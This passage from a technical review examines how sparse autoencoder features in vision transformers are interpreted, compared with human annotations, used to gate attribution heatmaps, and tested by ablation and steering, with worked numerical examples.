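Similar confusions occurred when Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to labels that people had given to images, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. The feature that best matched "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its top images, one of them with no visible ball. The features matched to "orange upperparts" in birds were also strongly active for birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent the colour but not its position.

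### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Attention mixes information between patches, so the patches marked in step 3 may not be the ones that activated the feature. Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), a method by Han and colleagues, addresses this by producing a different heatmap for the feature. It starts from the feature's activation at one token, usually the one where it is strongest, and uses AttnLRP to carry relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers to the input patches. The resulting scores, called the feature's effective receptive field, show how much each patch contributed to the activation.

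One study trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14, using 500 million ImageNet patches. One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but its effective receptive field highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The study reports that this feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. A subtler case is the "roaring face" feature, which seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose. Someone who labelled it "open mouth" would wrongly expect a close-up of a mouth to activate it.

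To see how common this is, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their effective receptive field. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the class token, which has no location. The number rose sharply in the higher layers, to about 14 of 100 in layer 22 of 24. Many of these later features were abstract or combined several things, such as "knight in armour" and "three". The count depends on the researchers' judgement, and because they inspected only 100 features per layer, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be from 7% to 21%. Even in that layer, the active patches were a reasonable guide for most features.

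They also ran an insertion test on the feature's activation, restoring patches in order of either their effective receptive field scores or the feature's activation on them. Ordering by effective receptive field scores recovered the feature's activation much faster across the layers and did slightly better even for features that were active in the right place. AttnLRP gave better orders than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients or KernelSHAP, which estimates scores from many partly masked inputs.

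Like other tests that blank out most of an image, this one uses inputs unlike the training data. An effective receptive field is also only a heatmap, so it shows which parts of the image matter but not which of their properties do. If the heatmap for feature 4,127 covers the dog's cheek, the researcher still has to change the fur's colour and texture separately to find out which one activates the feature. Each map needs a forward and a backward pass, so CaFE is more practical for the few highest-scoring features than for the whole dictionary.

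*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, reports an extreme mismatch between where a feature is active and what causes it. Classification relied on "Elsewhere" features, which are active across the image except on the object, but disappear if the object is removed. In the dog photograph, such a feature would cover the lawn and contribute strongly to "dog". A researcher who looked only at the active patches would conclude that the model had used the grass. Painting out the dog would reveal the mistake, because the feature would also disappear from the lawn.

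*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) offers a test that can screen for features whose locations are unreliable. The paper notes that a feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to the texture of its fur. For ViT-B/16, the test enlarges the image to 15 by 15 patches and takes two crops of 14 by 14, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 169 identical patches, but each patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings in the two crops.

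The Contextual Dependency Score measures how far the feature's activation moves between the two crops, as a fraction of the shared area's diagonal, averaged over five images. A fur-texture feature should stay on the same fur and score close to zero, while a feature that depends on the whole scene may jump to another patch. The high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues described also jump. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to them moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for other tokens. Ro and colleagues removed the low-scoring and high-scoring features separately and found that the low-scoring ones mainly carried fine spatial detail and the high-scoring ones mainly carried the overall scene. A high-scoring feature can still have a cause in a specific part of the image, such as the pills behind "Despair", but finding it requires an attribution method.

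### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues asked how well SAE features match concepts that people use. They trained SAEs on the final class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, using CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They scored each match with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on exactly the images that have the attribute:

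F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of images activating the feature that also have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that also activate the feature. Because an SAE can split one concept among several features, Klotz and colleagues allowed up to three features per attribute. Their algorithm chooses the best-matching feature, sets aside the images that feature covers, and repeats this on the remaining images until F1 stops improving.

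Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. Feature A is active on 60 of them and on 20 birds without stripes, so its F1 score is 0.67. Feature B is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 10 more birds without stripes. Together they cover 90 of the 100 striped birds with 30 false positives, which raises F1 to 0.82. Groups of features like this matched the attributes better than single features did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute in one SAE, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

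A match can still be due to something that accompanies the attribute, as with tennis and the ball. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score for these pairs, TAPAScore, is

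TAPAScore = (average change in the features for the added attribute) − (average change in the features for the removed one)

where a group of features counts as 1 if any of them is active and 0 otherwise. If the "spotted" group switches on in 40% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where nothing is added.

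TAPAScore, which measures how features respond to edits, fell to almost zero for an SAE with random weights. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most activating images are, barely changed. In top-k SAEs trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, matches between features and annotations improved up to a dictionary of 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Every type of SAE remained well below classifiers trained directly on the embeddings to recognize each attribute. Much of the information about these concepts was therefore in the embeddings but not in matching features.

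The matched group also wrongly switched on or off for attributes that the edit had left alone, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but editing a bird to have a spotted breast would then produce false signals about many other attributes. Flawed edits may explain some of these, since a blind recheck rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

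They recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of patches. The bird SAEs were trained on only one token per image, and for two types of SAE, reconstruction error grew with dictionary size, which suggests overfitting.

### Predicting activations from a label

Annotations can test only concepts that someone has listed. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead tested whether a written label predicts a feature's activation. The hypothesis in the title holds that a network's activations are sums of nearly perpendicular directions, each of which matches a concept people can understand. Their procedure for each feature is:

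1. Divide its ten most activating images into grids of 4 by 4, and have the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 describe every cell.
2. Give a Gemma language model the descriptions and activations for five of these images, and ask for the common concept in one sentence.
3. Give Gemma that sentence and the descriptions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict each cell's activation.
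4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The test covered 200 features for each of the 27 combinations of three SAE types, three backbones and three datasets. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. For the first 100 features of one SAE, it was 0.35, and it fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions, so the descriptions contained real information. But at the final layer of DINO on birds, SAE features reached 0.35 and the raw entries of the embedding reached 0.28, a smaller advantage than the usual arguments against neurons would lead one to expect.

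In a small study with 16 people and two features, "branches" and "water", participants wrote their own labels and predicted the activations. Gemma scored higher on both (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, 0.88 against 0.63 for water). Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, but with so few images, the true correlation could be from 0.13 to 0.87.

Each feature may still have a single meaning despite the low scores. For ViT-B/16, each cell covers about 12 patches, so the activation of a feature for thin white strokes might be averaged away, or the description might omit the strokes. Any error by LLaVA or Gemma also lowers the score, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their SAEs were also hardly sparse. The top-k type kept 20% of its 12,288 features active, or about 2,460 per token, and scored 0.02 to 0.16. The type that kept at most 100 active scored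 0.28 to 0.43, so sparser top-k SAEs might have done better.

Chiaburu and colleagues also report that interpretability measures mostly disagree with one another. Across the 27 combinations, their score didn't correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score, reconstruction quality or sparsity. The comparison with the monosemanticity score is weak evidence. The version they used divides by the total number of image pairs, so a feature active on only 10 of 1,000 images would score below 0.0001 even if those 10 images were identical. Still, both this study and the one by Klotz and colleagues give reasons not to infer a feature's meaning from a single summary score.

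### Influential features without a human name

Some features contribute strongly to a prediction but have no convincing label. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* generated three labels for each of 7,690 active features and kept the best one. It then rejected labels that overlapped poorly with the feature's active region, or that produced pictures which activated the feature only weakly. This left about 5,000 features with a label and more than a third without one. *From Activation to Intervention* also reports that people find many features difficult to describe.

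A feature may match no named concept for several reasons. The list of concepts may be too short. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched features represent low-level patterns or backgrounds that nobody annotated but that the model still uses. The feature may also be only part of a concept, like the two features for striped bellies, and can then be interpreted only together with others. Fel and colleagues make the more radical proposal that a token may be a mixture of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours, and that a concept may be a region around such an example. A single direction could then influence the prediction without matching any concept.

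A researcher can describe what a feature does without naming it. Suppose a feature adds 0.9 to the "dog" logit and is active along the lower edge of the dog. Its effective receptive field covers both the fur and the grass there, and painting out either one halves its activation. These measurements describe the feature's role in this photograph. Labeling it "an animal touching the ground" is a broader claim, which implies that the feature will also respond to a cat on a carpet and a horse on sand. If it doesn't, the researcher should drop the label, but the measurements are still valid.

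The report should include influential features that have no name, along with their scores, the patches that activate them and a few example images at different activation strengths. If the named features add 2.1 to the difference between the "dog" and "sheep" logits, the unnamed ones add 1.4 and the reconstruction error adds 0.5, a report that lists only fur, ears and muzzle accounts for little more than half of the difference. For named features, giving each label's accuracy on new images helps readers tell a well-tested "fur" label from a guess based on five pictures.

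## Using feature scores to correct a heatmap

Feature scores can also be used to correct the heatmap. TransMM multiplies attention by its gradient, so its map only indirectly reflects what a patch token contains. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Wien, scores the SAE features in each patch, sums them, and brightens or dims the patch in TransMM's map accordingly. On ImageNet, this feature-gradient gating raised TransMM's SaCo from 0.250 to 0.337.

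The work exists as the thesis, a project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), and a short workshop paper with a supplement, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* by Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat. The three versions differ in their settings and some of their results. Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat presented the paper in June 2026 at *How Do Vision Models Work?*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR.

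### From features to a gate

For each layer chosen for gating, the thesis's procedure is:

1. Run the image through the model and backpropagate from the chosen logit. Record the residual-stream vector x of every patch token and its gradient g.
2. Encode x with an SAE trained on that layer, which gives a list of feature activations.
3. Take the dot product of g with each feature's decoder direction, which estimates how fast the logit changes as that feature grows.
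4. Multiply each result by the feature's activation and add up all the products. The sum is the patch's score, s.
5. Compare s with the scores of the other patches: normalized score = (s − median) / (1.4826 × median deviation).
6. Turn the normalized score into a gate: gate = c^tanh(κ × normalized score).
7. Multiply the patch's column in TransMM's attention table by the gate, then continue with TransMM as usual.

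Steps 3 and 4 compute activation times gradient for SAE features. The median deviation in step 5 is the median distance of the patch scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. In step 6, c is the largest possible gate, and κ sets how quickly the gate approaches that limit. Tanh keeps the exponent between −1 and 1, so with c = 10 every gate lies between 0.1 and 10.

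Suppose one patch of the dog photograph lies on the dog's outline and contains both fur and grass. Its token has two entries, and its gradient is (0.25, 0.5).

| | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Activation | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient · direction | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Feature score | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The patch's score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. If the median over all patches is 0.2 and the median deviation is 0.27, the normalized score is 0.8 / 0.40 = 2. With κ = 0.5 and c = 10, the gate is 10^tanh(1), or about 5.8. If TransMM's table has an entry of 0.2 for the class token's attention to this patch, the entry becomes 1.16. For a patch with a score of −0.6, the normalized score is −2 and the gate is about 0.17, so the same entry shrinks to 0.035.

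The class token's gate stays at 1. Šula's attention table includes the extra identity matrix that some later accounts of TransMM add, so the gate also multiplies a patch token's link to itself. In the example, a gated layer multiplies the token's existing relevance by 1 + 5.8 = 6.8 instead of 2, before counting any attention to other tokens. The patch then also counts for more whenever a later layer attends to it.

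The median score gives a gate of exactly 1, so about half the patches in any image get a gate below 1, even if every patch has a positive score. A dimmed patch may therefore still contain evidence for "dog", just less than the typical patch.

Adding up a patch's feature scores also discards the SAE's separation of the patch into features. In the earlier example, one patch had fur adding 5 and grass subtracting 2, while another had a watermark adding 3. If feature scores matched those contributions, both patches would score 3 and get the same gate.

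### Results on X-rays, endoscopy and ImageNet

Šula tested the method on COVID-QU-Ex, Hyperkvasir and ImageNet. COVID-QU-Ex contains 33,920 chest X-rays of people with COVID-19, people with other kinds of pneumonia, and healthy people. Hyperkvasir is a collection of endoscopy images, and Šula used only those of six anatomical landmarks, such as the pylorus. The tests used a separate fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for each medical dataset and a CLIP ViT-B/32 for 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images.

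All the SAEs had 49,152 features. In the thesis, the SAEs for the medical models kept 128 features active per token, and the ones for CLIP came from Joseph and colleagues' Prisma toolkit. Šula trained only on patch tokens because the method doesn't gate the class token.

The choice of layers made a large difference. On validation images from ImageNet, gating the best single layer raised SaCo by 24%, and gating layers 5, 6 and 10 together raised it by 40%. For the X-rays, the gain went from 4% with one layer to 10% with layers 2, 3 and 4. After also tuning κ and c for each dataset, Šula obtained these results on the test images:

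| Dataset | Map | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | Gated | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | Shuffled decoder | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Hyperkvasir | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | Gated | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | Shuffled decoder | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
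| | Gated | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | Shuffled decoder | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

Gating improved all nine scores, and every improvement was statistically significant except the one for pixel flipping on Hyperkvasir. The pixel-flipping scores can be compared only within a dataset.

On ImageNet, SaCo rose by 35%, while pixel flipping improved by only 3.5%. Unlike pixel flipping, SaCo is sensitive to the spread of the scores, and gates that range from 0.1 to 10 can increase that spread a great deal. The supplement has evidence that this matters. With layers 3, 4 and 9 gated on ImageNet validation images, Šula and colleagues varied the base of the gate's exponential, which corresponds to c:

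| Largest gate | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaCo | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.426 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.321 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 8.149 | 8.139 | 8.305 | 8.515 |

SaCo kept rising with stronger gates, even after the ranking began to worsen. Some of the SaCo gain may therefore come from the wider spread of scores instead of a better choice of patches. Stretching TransMM's own scores to the same spread, without changing their order, would test this. The gain in faithfulness correlation on the X-rays is harder to dismiss, since it rose by 43% while pixel flipping improved by 10.8%.

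The project page and the thesis report different Hyperkvasir results for the gated map. SaCo is 0.727 on the project page and 0.656 in the thesis, and faithfulness correlation is 0.550 on the project page and 0.525 in the thesis. The TransMM scores for Hyperkvasir are identical, and the figures for the other two datasets match. The workshop version differs more from the thesis. Its medical SAEs use an L1 penalty instead of top-k, and it gates layers 3, 4 and 6 for Hyperkvasir and layers 3, 4 and 9 for ImageNet. Its chosen limit for ImageNet is 5, which gives a validation SaCo of 0.384. The 0.409 in the supplement's layer comparison is for a limit of 10. Neither number is comparable with the thesis's 0.337, which comes from test images and different layers.

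The thesis's test table includes no heatmap method other than TransMM, so it omits FullGrad+ with LibraGrad, which outperformed TransMM in tests by Mehri and colleagues. Feature-gradient gating uses unrepaired gradients in both the attention table and the gate, so LibraGrad's repair might improve it further or make the gate unnecessary.

### The gate doesn't depend on the features

The supplement to the workshop paper contains a short derivation with large consequences for how to interpret these results. Let f_k be the activation of feature k and d_k its decoder direction. The patch's score is

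s = sum over k of f_k × (g · d_k) = g · (sum over k of f_k × d_k) = g · x̂

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the token, without the constant offset that the SAE adds at the end. The middle step only moves g outside the sum, which is always possible because a dot product is linear. So the score is the gradient times the reconstruction, and how the SAE divides that reconstruction among features makes no difference.

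In the worked example, the reconstruction is 3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (6.4, −1.2). Its dot product with the gradient is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, the same score as before. Another SAE might describe the same token as 6.4 units of a feature along (1, 0) and 1.2 units of one along (0, −1). Their scores are 1.6 and −0.6, which also add to 1.0. The gate is still 5.8, even if neither feature corresponds to anything a person could recognize.

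Šula describes the method as adding semantic structure to the heatmap. However, for a given reconstruction, the meaning of the features can't affect the map. Šula and colleagues note that the SAE provides individual feature scores, which the gradient and the token alone don't. These scores are useful for inspecting a patch, but they affect its brightness only through their sum.

A simpler explanation for the improvement is that g · x̂ estimates the effect of a token's content through all the later layers, including their value vectors and MLPs. These enter TransMM's formula only through the gradient of the attention weights. If so, the gate would help even without dividing tokens into features, because it adds information about each token as a whole.

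The same algebra applies to *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026). A transcoder is like an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The paper multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient along its decoder direction, then sums over features and layers to score each image patch. It removes the highest-scoring patches to compare how faithfully transcoders and SAEs divide up the computation. In each layer, though, the patch score depends only on the features' combined output, so this test can compare the quality of that output but not of the individual features.

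The identity also limits what can be learned from the thesis's ablations, which scored patches by activations alone or by gradients alone. Using only activations usually raised SaCo by 2% to 6% on validation images. Using only gradients also improved SaCo, and on Hyperkvasir it gave a better SaCo score than the full method. On the other metrics, it was generally no better than TransMM. Šula concludes that both parts are necessary.

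The gradient-only score adds up g · d_k for all 49,152 features, including those absent from the patch. This equals the dot product of g with the sum of all decoder directions, and that sum is the same for every patch of every image. The score's weak results show only that this fixed vector is a poor substitute for the token, not that the gradient needs meaningful features to be useful.

### What shuffling the decoder tests

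To test whether the features' meaning matters, Šula randomly reassigned the decoder's directions to features, so a fur feature's activation might be paired with the direction for printed text. This lowered the scores on all three datasets (see the results table). Šula calls this strong evidence that the gains require "semantic alignment", arguing that shuffling preserves reconstruction quality.

Shuffling preserves the activations but attaches them to the wrong directions, so they no longer add up to the token. If fur and grass trade directions in the worked example, the reconstruction changes from (6.4, −1.2) to (6.4, 1.2). The patch's score rises from 1.0 to 2.2 because the 5 units of grass now count as fur. With 49,152 directions to shuffle, the reconstruction would usually bear little resemblance to the original token. The control therefore shows that the gate works better with a roughly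 correct token vector, which would be true even if the features were meaningless.

Because of the identity, a control that kept the reconstruction but destroyed the meaning of the features would produce exactly the same map, so it could not show whether that meaning affects the gate.

Šula's thesis reports that real features beat shuffled ones on SaCo by 7.3% for the X-rays, 8.9% for Hyperkvasir and 39.3% for ImageNet, but the first two figures are absolute differences (0.073 and 0.089) and the third is relative. In relative terms, the margins are about 17%, 16% and 39%. On Hyperkvasir, the shuffled version still raised SaCo from 0.504 to 0.567, two fifths of the full method's gain, but did not noticeably improve the other two metrics. Šula suggests that the gain comes from sparsity removing noise. The wider spread of scores is at least as plausible an explanation, since shuffled directions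 no longer give a cleaned-up version of the token.

A more informative comparison leaves out the SAE altogether. The workshop version has a baseline of this kind, called Direct, which multiplies the gradient by the token's actual vector:

Direct score = g · x = g · x̂ + g · e

Here e is everything missing from x̂, namely the SAE's offset and its reconstruction error. If Direct improves TransMM as much as the SAE version does, the SAE contributes nothing to the heatmap. If the SAE version does better, leaving out e must have helped. This result would not prove that the features' meaning matters, because a simpler filter, such as subtracting the average token, might have the same effect.

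The supplement derives the difference, but neither it nor the thesis's test table gives scores for Direct. The rise from 0.250 to 0.337 could therefore have an explanation that doesn't involve features. High explained variance doesn't rule this out. The SAEs for CLIP explain about 98% of the variance in most layers, but the offset is outside x̂, and the remaining error might point along the gradient. In the example, an omitted part equal to (0.4, −0.4) would lower the score from 1.0 to 0.9 and, with the same median and spread, the gate from 5.8 to 5.1.

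The omitted part is whatever this SAE failed to reconstruct from its active features, so an SAE with different sparsity would omit something else. Šula and colleagues describe the omitted part as lying in directions orthogonal to the learned features, but with 49,152 learned directions in a 768-dimensional space, probably no direction is orthogonal to all of them.

Direct also can't rank patches just before the last layer. That layer uses patch tokens only after LayerNorm, which removes their length, so gradient times token is close to zero for every patch. The SAE score can be nonzero, but by the identity it equals −g · e, so it comes entirely from what the SAE left out. The supplement numbers the layers from 0 to 11 and uses the residual stream after each one. If the thesis does the same, this problem affects layer 10, one of its three layers for ImageNet. It would be worth running both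 versions without that layer.

### Faces, watermarks and fur

Šula also examined individual features to see why the maps changed. Šula took the 100 ImageNet images whose scores had improved most across the three metrics, found the patches whose relevance had changed most, and identified the feature that contributed most to each patch's change. To study failures, Šula looked at images whose scores gating had made worse. The feature names below are Šula's interpretations of the ten validation images that most activate each feature.

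| Layer, feature | Responds to | Effect on the map | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10968 | Eyes and noses | Dims faces | Academic gown, cloak, golden retriever |
| 6, 37778 | Text and watermarks | Dims copyright labels | Several |
| 9, 6561 | Red textures | Dims red backgrounds | Hamper, perfume |
| 6, 20254 | Animal fur | Brightens fur | Schipperke, border collie |
| 6, 20254 | Animal fur | Dims fur | Pekinese; giant panda (failure) |
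| 6, 8584 | Feathers and animal skin | Dims the animal | Vulture, bald eagle (failures) |

TransMM's map for "academic gown" highlighted the wearer's face, and gating moved the emphasis towards the gown. The metrics improved on these images, so the patches that gained relevance probably affected the score more than those that lost it.

The failures also involved dimming. For the Pekinese, Šula suggests that dimming the fur directed attention to features that distinguish the breed better, such as face shape. For the giant panda, dimming the fur made the map less faithful. On pictures of vultures and bald eagles, the feather feature dimmed the birds and left featureless silhouettes. This feature lowered relevance in 96% of the cases where it appeared, and it was the most frequent cause of worse scores in layer 6. Without running the tests, someone looking at a single gated map couldn't tell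 whether the correction had made it better or worse.

In similar examples from the supplement, a layer 7 feature for dog faces dims the heatmap over the faces of a komondor and a basenji. Šula and colleagues explain that a generic dog face doesn't help distinguish breeds, but the same feature might well be evidence for a class that was simply "dog". A layer 6 text feature dims the heatmap over a watermark and a date stamp, but also over the words "FUEL DOOR" near an odometer and the logo on a photocopier. Šula and colleagues call all of this text spurious, although dashboard lettering could be legitimate evidence for an odometer.

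These examples were selected for large changes in the map, so they don't show how often gating helps or harms in this way. Some also come from layers that aren't in the final tests. The supplement's examples are from layers 6 and 7, while its chosen layers for ImageNet are 3, 4 and 9. Two of the features in the thesis are from layer 9, which isn't one of the three layers in its final tests.

### Whether a dimmed patch was unimportant to the model

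The gate changes only the heatmap, after the model has made its prediction. Dimming the copyright labels therefore could not have prevented the model from using text as a shortcut, although Šula writes that it probably did. If a watermark influenced the logit, dimming it on the map would not have removed that influence.

A patch can become dimmer because its score is positive but below the median, even though the estimate still counts its content in favour of the class. It can also become dimmer because its score is negative, meaning its content is estimated to lower the logit, which is an influence too. For instance, a face might count against "academic gown" because the model associates faces with other classes. TransMM already removes negative products of attention and gradient, and the gate can dim such a patch further, so evidence against a class looks much like no evidence in the heatmap.

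LayerNorm can also give a feature a negative score, even if no later component uses that feature. A feature that makes up a large part of a token reduces the relative size of everything else in it, so removing the feature would let the rest of the token have more effect on the next layer. The thesis describes a feature in layer 10 that responds to blur and generic edges and consistently dims patches across unrelated classes. Šula interprets it as a filter for background noise, but LayerNorm's rescaling could produce the same pattern.

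Attributing a change to one feature is also uncertain in such dense SAEs. The supplement reports an average of 1,718 active features per token for CLIP in layer 6. The face feature, number 10968, appears in both the thesis and the supplement, so it evidently comes from this SAE. The largest of some 1,700 contributions may still be a small part of their sum. In the workshop version's medical SAEs, between 736 and 2,281 features are active per token on average, although each token is a vector of only 768 numbers. At that density, many other combinations of features could reconstruct the token equally well and give the same gate, but with a different feature ranked first.

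The location can also mislead. Han and colleagues found mismatches between active patches and the causes of their activation, so dimming a patch because of a "face" feature doesn't establish that the face was in that patch.

If gating dimmed the watermark in the dog photograph, the watermark feature's score before summing would be more useful than the map. Suppose the feature's score is +0.3 in a patch whose total is 0.1, below the median of 0.2. The gate dims the patch even though, by this estimate, the watermark raised the "dog" logit. Painting out the watermark and running the model again would test the estimate.

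## Checking the answer by changing features and tracing them through layers

Suppose activation times gradient puts the fur feature's contribution to "dog" at 1.2 and the watermark feature's at 0.3. Changing the features inside the network and rerunning the model tests these estimates. Tracing a feature back through earlier layers helps identify what produced it.

### Predict, change, compare

For the dog photograph, a researcher would take these steps:

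1. Choose an output, such as the "dog" logit minus the "sheep" logit, and write down how much removing each feature should change it.
2. Set the fur feature to zero in every patch where it is active, run the remaining layers and record the change.
3. Repeat this with the feature at half strength and at one and a half times its strength, staying within the range it reaches on real photographs.
4. Remove control features that are active in the same patches and have similar activations.
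5. Edit the photograph, for example by repainting the fur as bare skin, and record both the fur feature's activation and the output.

The controls need to match in size because any large disturbance can lower a logit. If a feature's direction has length 1, removing an activation of 5 moves the token by a distance of 5. A feature drawn at random from a dictionary of 49,152 is usually inactive, so removing it changes nothing, and almost any active feature looks important by comparison. If removing the fur feature lowers the logit by 1.2 and removing matched controls lowers it by 0.1 on average, the fur feature matters. If the controls lower it by 1.0, most of the drop probably comes from disturbing the tokens.

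| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature lowers the output far more than removing controls | The model used this direction here | Whether the direction stands for fur |
| Removing the feature changes nothing | The prediction didn't depend on this feature alone | Whether something else took over, or the SAE captured only part of the property |
| Strengthening the feature raises the output | Later layers respond to the direction | Whether the feature mattered at its original strength |
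| Repainting the fur lowers both the feature and the output | Fur affects both | Whether the effect on the output passes through the feature |

Activation patching can answer the question in the last row. Suppose repainting the fur lowers the output by 2.0. The researcher runs the repainted photograph again, but sets the fur feature's activations to their values from the original. If the output recovers by 1.5, about three quarters of the effect passed through that feature.

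### Removing a feature without disturbing the rest

The obvious way to remove a feature is to encode the token with the SAE, set the feature to zero and pass on the new reconstruction. This also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid the problem by computing the reconstruction error first and adding it back after the change. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels out:

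new token = old token + (new activation − old activation) × feature's direction

The earlier patch has 3 units of fur along (0.8, 0.6) and 5 units of grass along (0.8, −0.6), so its reconstruction is (6.4, −1.2). If its real token is (7, −1), the error is (0.6, 0.2). Removing grass and adding the error back gives (3, 2). Removing grass without adding the error back gives (2.4, 1.8), and part of any change in the logit would come from the missing error.

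Stevens and colleagues applied this to layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16 and found a feature that responded to blue feathers. When they suppressed it in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This change is more informative than a drop in the blue jay score alone, because general damage to the tokens would be unlikely to produce such a fitting look-alike.

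They also trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's output to label every patch of an image. After they suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches, the classifier relabelled the beach as "earth, ground" and "water" and largely kept its labels for the other regions. They suppressed the feature just before the final layer, so the network had little opportunity to compensate for the change or spread its effect. The evidence consists of individual examples, which can't show how often such a prediction fails.

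### Keeping or removing a class's top features

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how groups of features affect ImageNet accuracy. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the 11th layer of a CLIP ViT-B/16. For each class, they ranked the features by how many patches of the class's training images each was active on. They then either kept only the top features or removed only those, and let the rest of the model classify the image.

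The original model was right 68.25% of the time. Passing the activations through the SAE with every feature on lowered accuracy to 64.82%, and switching every feature off lowered it to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing a class's top features clearly reduced accuracy, and the loss grew as more were removed. Keeping more of them raised accuracy. Removing or keeping the same number of random features, or of features common throughout the dataset, had little effect until the number became large.

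The random features are a weak control because most of them would have been inactive. The features common throughout the dataset are a better control because they are active on many images. Removing them still did much less harm, so the model does seem to rely on class-specific features. The result for keeping features is harder to interpret because Lim and colleagues appear to have chosen each image's features according to its true class. If so, the selection itself gives the model information about the answer.

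MaPLe adapts CLIP to new tasks by adding a few trained tokens. On a dataset of flowers, this raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1% on the classes used for training, while each class's list of top features hardly changed. The same features can lead to different predictions, depending on how the rest of the model uses them. Changing a feature in one model therefore doesn't establish its role in an adapted copy.

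### Steering CLIP

Steering means setting a feature to a chosen strength and measuring how the output changes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in every patch of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and measured the change in probability for 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. If a feature shifts nearly all the probability evenly onto n words, it scores about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to ten words.

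Of 12,000 features sampled in layer 11, 1,322 passed the threshold, and about 100 moved all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". The steering strength was 150 because larger values had no further effect. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such strong steering may push activations too far outside their normal range, which could be why many other features had diffuse effects or none. For the same reason, a feature that produces "dragon" at this strength may not have contributed to any real prediction of "dragon".

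They report that steering SAE features gave access to about 550 concepts, compared with 50 for steering single entries of the residual stream. Both figures come from a 25% sample of layer 11, about 12,000 features but only 192 entries. The entries gave access to more concepts per unit tested, so the SAE's advantage comes from having many more features.

Suppressing features is closer to what the dog photograph requires. Joseph and colleagues selected SAE features that were more active on images with an unwanted cue than on images without it, then set them to zero. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, removing features for blond hair to improve gender classification raised accuracy in the worst group from 77.78% to 81.11%. On Waterbirds, removing background features raised worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to 24.61%. Removing residual stream entries chosen the same way gave at most 78.89%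 on CelebA and no gain on Waterbirds. The reported percentages fit groups of 180 and 642 images, so the SAE gains probably amount to 6 and 14 more images classified correctly.

When Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. The best layer was 2 or 5 for backgrounds, depending on the loss allowed, and between 7 and 9 for hair. They suggest that properties that span much of the image, such as backgrounds, become mixed with others in early layers, while local ones remain separable for longer.

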